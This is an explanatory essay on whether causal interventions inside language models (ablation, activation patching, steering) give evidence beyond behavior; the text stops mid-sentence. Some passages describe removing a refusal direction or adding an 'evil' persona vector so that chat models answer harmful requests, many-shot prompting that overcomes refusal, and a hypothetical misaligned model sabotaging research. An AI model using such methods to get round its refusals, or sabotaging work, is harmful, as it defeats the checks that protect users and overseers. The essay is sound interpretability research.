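# Causal interventions on a neural network's internals as evidence beyond its behavior

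## What is an intervention on a network's internals, and what is measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in these steps (the weights), and nobody decides in advance what each step is for, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a trained network reaches its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by taking the computation apart. Its main experimental tool is the causal intervention, in which a researcher runs the network, changes some of the intermediate numbers partway through, lets the rest of the arithmetic proceed as usual, and looks at the output.

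Researchers more commonly study a network with behavioral tests, in which they run the unaltered network on a chosen input and record the output. An intervention changes the network's internals, so it seems to offer more evidence. But researchers usually judge an intervention by the network's output too, so how much more evidence it offers depends on exactly what they change and what they measure.

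### How a language model computes

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The usual description of their internals owes a lot to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, one per token position. GPT-2 XL, the largest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and uses vectors with 1,600 entries.

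No layer replaces the vectors. Each one adds to them, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: for each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what it finds there, and adds the result to the stream. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, passing the products through a nonlinear function, and multiplying by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle of that calculation are the MLP's neurons. For token position i and layer l, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step as

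h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities of the next token.

A network's activations at an internal point are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate the contribution of each head and each MLP, then record, delete or replace it. The site of an intervention is where it happens, which can be a layer, a token position, a head, a neuron, or a direction in the space of possible vectors.

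### Cutting the network in two

Pick a site and call everything that the network does up to that point h, and everything downstream of it g. Then the network is

f(x) = g(h(x))

where x is the input. A behavioral test picks x and reads f(x). An intervention runs the network on x, puts some other value h′ in place of h(x), and reads g(h′).

This is exact when the site is the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, because nothing else carries information forward. For a smaller site, such as one head, some information from the prompt reaches the output without passing through the site, so g also depends on the prompt. Where this matters, we write g_b(h′) for the output when the network runs on prompt b with the site set to h′.

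Behavioral testing can also be seen as a causal intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's behavior as a causal system with two variables, an input that causes an output. A Stanford AI Lab blog post adds that giving a model an input counts as intervening on the input variable. On this view, interpretability researchers differ from behavioral testers only in having more variables to set.

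Some interventions only reproduce the network's ordinary behavior. If the inserted value is the one the network would have computed anyway, the output is f(x). If the researcher replaces the whole stream at one layer with the stream from another prompt of the same length, the output is the network's ordinary output on that other prompt. Neither experiment provides more evidence than a behavioral test would. Anything new has to come from partial replacements, which leave the state downstream a mixture of the two runs, or from inserted values that don't come from any prompt.

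### Ablation, patching and steering

The three standard interventions differ only in what they put in place of h(x).

Ablation removes a component's contribution. It resembles the lesion studies of neuroscience, in which damage to a brain region and a resulting deficit suggest that the region had a part in the lost ability. The crudest version sets the activation to zero:

h′ = 0

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried this on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and got noisy results. Their diagnosis was that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so that deleting the head also upsets calculations that have nothing to do with the question. They preferred mean ablation, which inserts the average activation over N reference inputs:

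h′ = (1/N) Σ h(x_j)

Averaging removes whatever varies across the reference inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of reference inputs determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One name occurs twice in all such sentences, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which is useful for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, built from the same template as the original to keep the grammar intact.

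Resampling ablation avoids averages and inserts the activation from another input x′, drawn at random from the reference set:

h′ = h(x′)

Activation patching uses the same formula with a source that the researcher picks on purpose. The base prompt b is the input whose run the researcher alters, and the source prompt s is the input that supplies the inserted activation. The output is

g_b(h(s))

Patching can run in either direction, with corrupted activations going into a clean run (noising) or clean ones into a corrupted run (denoising).

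Steering adds to the activation where the other methods overwrite it:

h′ = h(x) + c·v

Here v is a fixed vector and c sets the strength of the push. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) defines v as the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", at one layer. Adding that vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for the topic of weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Steering appeals to practitioners because it usually needs less data than further training and leaves the weights unchanged, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. It is usually used to control the output,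 whereas ablation and patching are mostly used to find out which parts of the network matter for what.

### The Colosseum and the Louvre

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain patching with an example of factual recall. They ask which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

The researcher needs a second prompt that is as similar as possible to the first but has a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". Suppose the candidate sites are the MLP outputs. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, the source, and saves every MLP output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, the base, but replaces one MLP's output with its saved Louvre output. Everything downstream runs normally, and the researcher reads the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", which usually fall between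 their values for the two unaltered prompts. The researcher repeats the second run for each MLP, and the sites where the answer moves furthest toward "Paris" are the candidates for handling the landmark.

An ablation at the same site would have given a less specific result. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry many facts, including that the text is in English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating an activation disturbs the output if any of these facts mattered. A patch disturbs only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which property the experiment traces.

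| Base prompt | Source prompt | What a successful patch locates |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | where the model handles the landmark and recalls facts about it |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | what determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls |

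A patch that swaps activations between two prompts misses whatever the prompts share. Suppose some component registers that the name of a place should come next. Its activation is much the same for prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping one for the other changes almost nothing. The component's measured effect is close to zero, even though the model may need it. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will not find whatever part of the model determines that the answer is a country.

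The prompts should also line up token by token, so that the saved activation from one position goes into the matching position. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore replace key words only with similar ones of the same token length.

### Scoring the result

"Moves toward Paris" needs a number. The most common choice is the logit difference, the gap between the logits of two candidate answers:

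LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the difference between two logits is more informative than a single logit. A difference of d makes one answer e^d times as probable as the other. On the sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favor of the correct name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

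To compare sites, Zhang and Nanda rescale the difference so that 0 stands for the altered run as it would have been without the patch and 1 for the run that supplied the activation:

score = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

Suppose the model gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" 9 on the Colosseum prompt, so LD is −5. On the Louvre prompt it gives "Rome" 10 and "Paris" 13, so LD is 3. Patching one MLP output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run gives "Rome" 11 and "Paris" 12, so LD is 1. The score is (1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.75, which means that patching this one output moves LD three quarters of the way from its Colosseum value to its Louvre value.

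With the same numbers, the score can also be misleading. Suppose a different patch breaks the model so that every token in the vocabulary gets the same logit. Then LD is 0 and the score is 5/8, or about 0.63, although the patch has moved no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise looking at the individual logits too. The first patch raised the logit for "Paris" by three, but the second need not raise it at all.

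Other metrics have other faults. If the metric is only whether the model's preferred answer changed, the patch that reached an LD of 1 counts as a complete success, and a patch that reached −1, halfway by the normalized score, counts as a failure. Probabilities vary smoothly but distort the scale, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the entire output distribution with that of the clean run, so it reflects every change, including many that the researcher does not care about.

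These choices affect which components a study reports. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely in the Mary-and-John task. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they detected both heads when they scored patching by logit difference, but only one when they scored it by probability. They recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when metrics disagree, but they suggest computing several, which takes almost no extra compute once the runs are done.

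### Where the methods came from

One of the two lines of work that led to activation patching began with hypotheses about algorithms. The Stanford post illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at some hidden unit. To test this, we run the network on 1, 3, 5 (output 9) and on 4, 5, 6 (output 15), then insert the unit's value from the second run into the first. If the unit holds the partial sum, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention and propose using the term interchangeably with activation patching. The swap is the basic operation of causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network.

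The other line came from causal mediation analysis in statistics, which separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through something in between. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave neurons and attention heads the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%. To find how much of this shift passes through a given neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set the neuron to its value on the man prompt. Networks suit this analysis better than patients do, because a researcher can run the same sentence with and without the treatment but can't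 observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it.

Meng and colleagues developed the idea into causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", which impaired the model's recall of its city, and then restored single internal states to their values from the run without noise. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

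Vig and colleagues described their method as both structural and behavioral. It is structural because it singles out components inside the model, and behavioral because the evidence for each component's role is a change in the model's predictions.

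## Why might such an intervention be only another behavioral test?

A skeptic can agree that ablation, patching and steering change a network's internals and still doubt that they produce a new kind of evidence. Take refusal, which is what a chat model does when it declines a request, for instance a request for help with building a weapon. Suppose a researcher records the model's activations at one layer, both on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers. The researcher subtracts one average from the other, calls the resulting vector the refusal direction, and adds it to the activations on harmless prompts. The model now refuses those too. It is tempting to conclude that the researcher has found where the model represents refusal. The skeptic disagrees, and argues as follows:

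1. The researcher reads the effect of the intervention off the network's outputs, in this case the share of prompts that the model refuses.
2. The altered network is itself a system that the researcher tests from outside. It takes in a prompt and returns text, as the unaltered network does.
3. The researcher named the vector "refusal" because of its links to inputs and outputs, namely which prompts produce it and what the model writes when someone adds it.
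4. So the evidence is behavioral.

The premise about outputs matches how researchers define their terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the usual definitions. A component is necessary for a behavior if removing it makes the behavior disappear, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. Either way, the researcher checks for a behavior. Researchers also do this in more elaborate methods such as causal scrubbing, where they swap activations that should be interchangeable if their hypothesis is right. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes these swaps as "behavior-preserving", so a change in behavior counts against the hypothesis.

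For the premise about the altered network, recall that g_b(h′) is the output on prompt b with the site set to h′. The researcher picks b and h′ and records the output, which is how anyone would test a network with two inputs. Steering is an even clearer case. Adding the same vector at a layer, at every token position and on every run, has the same effect as changing a constant in that layer. GPT-2's layers already contain such constants, called biases, which are learned in training. So the steered model is an ordinary model with slightly different weights, and counting its refusals is an ordinary behavioral test of that model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend interventions as a way to explain what networks compute in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, but they too describe a manipulated model as "simply another model".

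Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support the premise about labels. When a researcher adds a vector at different strengths and the model becomes more or less polite, the experiment shows that output varies with strength. Saying that the model *represents* politeness adds the claim that the vector matches an internal variable that the model normally uses for politeness. The vector could instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take, and a different vector might work just as well. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that steering identifies a "control handle".

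### Three meanings of "beyond behavior"

A behavioral test, by definition, uses the unaltered network, so no intervention is literally a behavioral test. The skeptic must mean that interventions can't take us beyond what behavior teaches. But an experiment could go "beyond behavior" in at least three ways:

- It could provide a new kind of reading. The researcher measures something other than the output, such as activations downstream of the site.
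- It could create new test conditions. The researcher still reads the output, but first puts the network into a state that no prompt would produce.
- It could tell apart new hypotheses. The results favor one account of the network's workings over another, even though both accounts predict the same output for every prompt.

An experiment can change the condition without changing the kind of reading. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal which is which, but bringing a magnet close will. The observer uses the same eyes throughout, but the new condition separates two hypotheses that fit all the earlier observations.

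The network that adds three numbers is another example. A rival hypothesis might be that the hidden unit stores the sum of the last two numbers, not the first two. Both hypotheses give the right total for every input, so no behavioral test can separate them. But they disagree about what happens when the unit's value from the run on 4, 5, 6 is swapped into the run on 1, 3, 5. The original predicts 9 + 5 = 14, and the rival predicts 1 + 11 = 12. The researcher still reads only an output, as the skeptic says, but this output can distinguish hypotheses that outputs on ordinary inputs cannot. If the original hypothesis is right, the swap doesn't require an unusual state, because the network also combines a 9 at this unit with a 5 when it runs on 4, 5, 5.

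Conversely, setting a whole layer to zero creates a new condition, but if the model then produces gibberish, the result may not distinguish between any hypotheses that people hold.

So the skeptic can be right about all three premises and still be wrong about the conclusion. Each step of the argument depends on different questions:

| Step in the skeptic's argument | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
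| Researchers read the effect off outputs | What do researchers gain by measuring downstream activations instead? |
| The altered network is a system that researchers test from outside | Can an intervention create states that no input produces? When does it give the right answer by the wrong route? Can steering show how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test? |
| The label rests on links to inputs and outputs | How specific is the effect to the state that the researcher changed? What do ablation and patching show about necessity and sufficiency? Can the same results fit several explanations? |
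| So the evidence is behavioral | Can interventions tell apart mechanisms that agree on every input? Would more behavioral testing have found the same things? |

### Refusal on Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't settle questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal.

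On the rung of association, the researcher only observes. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. The question is whether knowing h helps to predict y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Decoding refusal from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the layer's activations and the decision to refuse.

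On the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value h̃, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃), and compares

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

A difference supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may be able to produce refusals. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

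Questions on the counterfactual rung concern a single event. For example, a model complied with one jailbreak prompt, and the researcher asks which change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim only about that run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which describes which variables affect which others and how.

The ladder partly supports the skeptic. Joshi and colleagues put changing the prompt, p(y | do(x = x′)), on the same rung as changing an activation, so patching an activation ranks no higher than comparing a model's answers to two prompts. But the rungs classify questions by their form, whatever variable they are about. Since f(x) = g(h(x)), changing the prompt tests g only at the values of h that some prompt produces. It also usually changes everything else in the network, so a researcher can rarely find a prompt that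 changes h alone.

I would put less weight on the gap between the upper two rungs than Joshi and colleagues do.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activations had come from a prompt about the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering such questions is to infer the hidden factors behind the observed event, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching performs only the second step. The missing steps matter a great deal when the question is about a patient who took a drug, since nobody knows all the hidden factors or can run the day again. A network has no such hidden factors once the researcher has fixed the weights and the prompt, so the researcher can rerun the prompt with only those activations changed.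 Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder, because to say that the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, a researcher has to know which activations amount to recognizing harm.

Researchers often claim more than their kind of evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper used the word "encodes" to describe a patching result. Joshi and colleagues judged the strength of each claim largely by its verb, so some of these gaps may be loose wording.

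### Do mental terms need behavior?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) develops the worry about labels, mainly as an objection to propositional interpretability. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) defines this as interpreting a system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Researchers in this program list the features of a mental state, look for an internal state of the network that has them, and label it as that mental state. One list for belief requires that the states be mostly true, fit together, occur across many topics, and guide what the model outputs.

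To find candidates, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the network's activations and predicts something about the input, such as whether a sentence is true. Friedman and Duede object that states other than belief could pass the test. One is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman describes as treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defense may accept that the client is innocent but privately doubt it. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide action and have to fit together. Philosophers tell the two apart by comparing contexts. Beliefs respond to evidence and don't change with the practical stakes, while acceptance varies with the stakes. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences doesn't test for this difference. It may not even separate "true" from "widely believed by experts",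 since the two labels would agree on most of the list.

The same difficulty affects findings about how a model's parts influence each other. Researchers who traced the internal steps of a Claude model as it wrote a rhyming couplet found that a rhyme word it didn't choose still influenced how it completed the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model's plan lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a plan B in mind and let it shape how they carry out plan A. Both readings fit the internal finding, and Friedman and Duede think that choosing between them requires looking more broadly at how the model behaves.

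They borrow their diagnosis from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers miss things when they study circuits without studying behavior. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field that they generate. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. A researcher who patches activations could similarly miss a mechanism because of the pair of prompts they choose.

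Friedman and Duede propose starting from a model's behavior in conversation and varying its prompts, tools, accumulated context and training. They want these tests to be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and gave them a related choice, such as which utensils to use. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models read or debated more about the topic, which the researchers could observe without looking inside the models.

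Most of the objections concern probes, which only measure associations. They apply to interventions only insofar as researchers test those on equally narrow sets of prompts, and researchers can patch or steer across many contexts. Friedman and Duede also count a change to a model's trained weights as a change of context. On that view, steering, which amounts to changing a bias, seems to count as behavioral analysis too, and the dispute becomes one about which alterations are informative. They expect work on internals to produce important results, but they deny that it is "the whole or even the largest part of the story".

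### Evidence that persuades

Ryan Greenblatt makes a narrower argument in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He asks what would get decision-makers to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model, because the model is misaligned (has goals that its developers didn't intend).

Suppose developers train an add-on to a model to report honestly what the model predicts, and the add-on reports that some proposed action would have terrible consequences. Humans can't see why, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would trigger a strong response, even if the method had excellent theoretical and empirical support. Greenblatt argues that to convince enough people, evidence must "bottom out" in behavior that many humans can understand. In a footnote, Greenblatt softens this to "at least partially",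 so a readout of malign reasoning could suffice if it also predicted what the model went on to do.

This claim is about persuasion, so people could still learn things from internals that they can't get others to act on. Greenblatt lists several uses for such knowledge. Researchers could use internals to find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, or try countermeasures and check them against a detector. Company staff who trust the evidence could change how they use the model. If a model had already sabotaged some research, examining its internals could help show whether it did so because of misalignment.

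If a steered model does something terrible, anyone can understand the output, but a critic can reply that the researcher made the model do it. Greenblatt similarly warns that searching for incriminating inputs with enough optimization might make any model look misaligned.

### The case for looking inside

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that inputs and outputs don't provide enough evidence about the mechanism that connects them. They discuss GPT-3's performance on tests of reasoning about another person's false beliefs. It did about as well as nine-year-old children on the classic versions, but much worse after a researcher made small changes to the stories. The skeptic can fairly point out that more behavioral testing was enough to expose this weakness.

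Their argument from the meaning of "represent" is harder to answer. On mainstream philosophical theories, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behavior in a way that suits the task, and can get the feature wrong. Probes test only the first of these conditions. Millière and Buckner compare them to a device that identifies block letters thrown into a pond from the ripples they make. The ripples carry information about the letters, but the pond doesn't use it. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether behavior changes accordingly.

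The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues offer as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, makes this idea exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. A simple algorithm sets B1 to 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, sets B2 the same way for the second pair, and answers yes if B1 = B2. Given two diamonds and two smiling faces, both variables are 1 and the answer is yes. If a researcher then sets B2 to 0, the answer changes to no, as if the faces had differed. B2 carries information about the faces, is used by the algorithm, and can be wrong. A state inside a neural network can be described the same way if interventions on it have the effects that the matching interventions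 on B2 would have.

This partly answers the premise about labels. B2's name does depend on inputs and outputs, whose meanings Geiger, Harding and Icard take as given. But it also depends on B2's place between them, and another network could give all the same answers without having any state in that place. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that a match between a network and an algorithm is easy to find if any mapping is allowed, however contrived.

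Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models alongside benchmarks. Two models may score the same on benchmarks even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. The paper requires claims about internals to be falsifiable by a targeted test, reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up again under changed conditions, and predictive, so that researchers can say in advance where a model will fail.

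They imagine a case of gender bias in translation. English doesn't indicate whether "the doctor" is a man, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, and the model picks the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that a single neuron controls this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might track being a doctor, which would make the model biased, or simply being male, which wouldn't. To find out which, researchers need inputs that have one property without the other, such as a sentence about a man with a different job. So the neuron's label does depend on tests with well-chosen inputs, as the skeptic says. But once researchers have settled the label, they can detect the bias in a single translation, whereas with outputs alone they would need to look for a pattern across a whole evaluation set.

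Lee and colleagues are candid that current methods fall short. They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features) | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (networks that must predict expert-chosen concepts before they answer) | yes | maybe | no |
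| Attention weights | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

They report that the effects of steering with features from sparse autoencoders vary widely from one input to another. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They don't rate ablation or patching.

Geiger, Harding and Icard want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new circumstances, which is close to the testing across contexts that Friedman and Duede ask for. The two sides disagree about whether looking inside the system helps. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located causal variables inside language models and found that these helped to predict the models' behavior on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail.

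## Can an intervention create internal states that no input produces?

The skeptic treats an altered network as one more system to test from outside. Testing it could still add evidence if the intervention put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, though not every intervention does this.

### Swapping all or part of a layer

Patching the entire residual stream at one layer only reproduces the model's ordinary output on the source prompt, since g(h(s)) = f(s).

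Some smaller patches add just as little as swapping a whole layer. In GPT-style models, the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" therefore have the same activations everywhere except at the last token, so swapping the residual stream at that token has the same effect as swapping the whole layer.

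Suppose we patch only the landmark's position in "The Colosseum is in", inserting the activation from the Louvre prompt halfway through the model. By then, the last position may already have picked up information about the Colosseum. The later layers then receive information about the Louvre at one position and the Colosseum at another, and it is hard to think of a prompt that would produce this. A steering vector also need not match the difference between the activations from any two runs.

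### Different prompts, different states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that no prompt produces the activations of a steered model, with probability one over the random weights the model had before training.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama-3.1-8B, allows more than 16 billion two-token prompts. All the prompts together still produce only finitely many activation vectors at a given layer, while the space of possible vectors is continuous, so prompts can produce almost none of the vectors in it.

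This doesn't settle the question, because a steered activation is not a random point. Researchers build steering vectors from the model's own activations, so a steered activation might land on another prompt's activation for some structural reason. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues extend a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. That proof goes as follows:

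1. Take two different prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token activation on s in a model with weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide when D(θ) = 0.
2. D is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. The operations inside a standard transformer all have this property, and adding or chaining them preserves it.
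3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is so thin that a random draw hits it with probability zero. Polynomials are a familiar case, since a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots.
4. D is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to write down weights that separate the prompts. If the last tokens differ, let the network pass its token vectors through unchanged and give the two tokens different vectors. If the prompts differ earlier, set one attention head to copy information from the first place where they differ.
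5. So random initial weights almost surely keep the two prompts apart. Since the number of prompts is finite, the same holds for all pairs at once.
6. Training preserves this. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without, so after any finite number of steps the weights still almost surely avoid the collisions.

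Someone can still create a collision deliberately by giving two words the same vector in the model's table, so that swapping them changes nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues searched for accidental collisions by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart, against a collision threshold of 0.000001.

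### Adding a steering vector

For steering, Mishra and colleagues use the same kind of distance but compare a natural activation with a steered one:

D(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r̃(s; θ) + v)‖²

Here v is the steering vector, and r̃ is what the model computes at a position after steering has changed the earlier positions. The analysis covers three kinds of vector.

If v is random, D is still real-analytic, and at v = 0 it equals the distance between the natural activations on s and s′, which isn't zero everywhere. So the steered activation on s almost surely differs from the natural activation on s′. Intuitively, at the first steered position only one vector, r(s′) − r(s), would turn the activation on s into the activation on s′.

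Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. The refusal direction, for example, is the mean activation on refused prompts minus the mean on answered ones. Because v then depends on the weights, the proof needs a new example of weights for which D isn't zero. In one of the examples, the model keeps only its position vectors, which mark each token's place in the prompt, so the steering vector reflects only the lengths of the contrast prompts. Adding v would turn an activation at position 5 into one at position 9 only if every positive prompt were nine tokens long and every negative prompt five, which isn't the case in real contrast sets.

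The proof by Mishra and colleagues requires at least two prompts on each side, because a vector computed from one prompt on each side can reproduce the activations of a real input. For example, Turner and colleagues computed a vector from "Love" and "Hate". Adding it at strength 1 to a run on "Hate", at the same layer and positions, gives exactly the activations on "Love". Mishra and colleagues also assume that the prompts on one side never all share the same token at the same position. Prompts to chat models violate this assumption as written because they all contain the same formatting markers, although the proof seems to need only a weaker condition.

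An adversary could choose v so that the steered activation at one position equals another prompt's activation. Adding the same v at the next position will almost surely not produce a match, because the two prompts' activations differ by a different vector there. A researcher who can choose a new vector for each position can match the other prompt at every position, but that is the same as the whole-layer patch.

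### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts on three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and gemma-3-1b. They steered the models either by subtracting a refusal direction, so that the models answered harmful requests, or by adding an "evil" persona vector. They used ten test prompts for each.

The main search used SipIt, an algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues designed to recover a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. On natural activations it recovered the prompts, with a distance of about zero for the correct token. On steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model, because the steered activation was far from what any token produced. The activation at the first position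 depends only on the first token, so this result rules out every prompt whose activations would match the steered ones position by position from the start. It does not rule out longer prompts in which the matching activations come later.

To cover some of those, they put up to 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. Enough such examples can get a model to comply, as steering does. On the Llama model, the examples began to overcome refusal at 32 and 64, but the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew. On the other two models, the distance also increased, but only slightly.

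Mishra and colleagues then asked the Llama model to copy out a steered response. It did so word for word, but the activations still didn't match. So a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same internal state. They sometimes write as if no prompt could elicit the steered behavior, but their proof is only about internal states. Many states lead to the same words, and prompts may well produce some of those states.

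### How near is near enough?

The theorem is about exact equality, so even adding a vector a billionth the size of the activation puts the model in a state that no prompt produces. In practice, processing several prompts in one batch can do the same, because it changes the activations slightly. Mishra and colleagues therefore had to accept near matches in their search, and got distances of exactly zero only when they ran prompts one at a time. The theorem also doesn't cover quantized models, which store their weights at low precision, although a quantized Llama model gave similar results in the experiments. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close steered activations come to natural ones.

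Closeness could matter more than equality if models respond similarly to similar states. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this with the two prompts about the house at the end of the street. Let A and B be the activations after the first layer at the last token of each prompt. They replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

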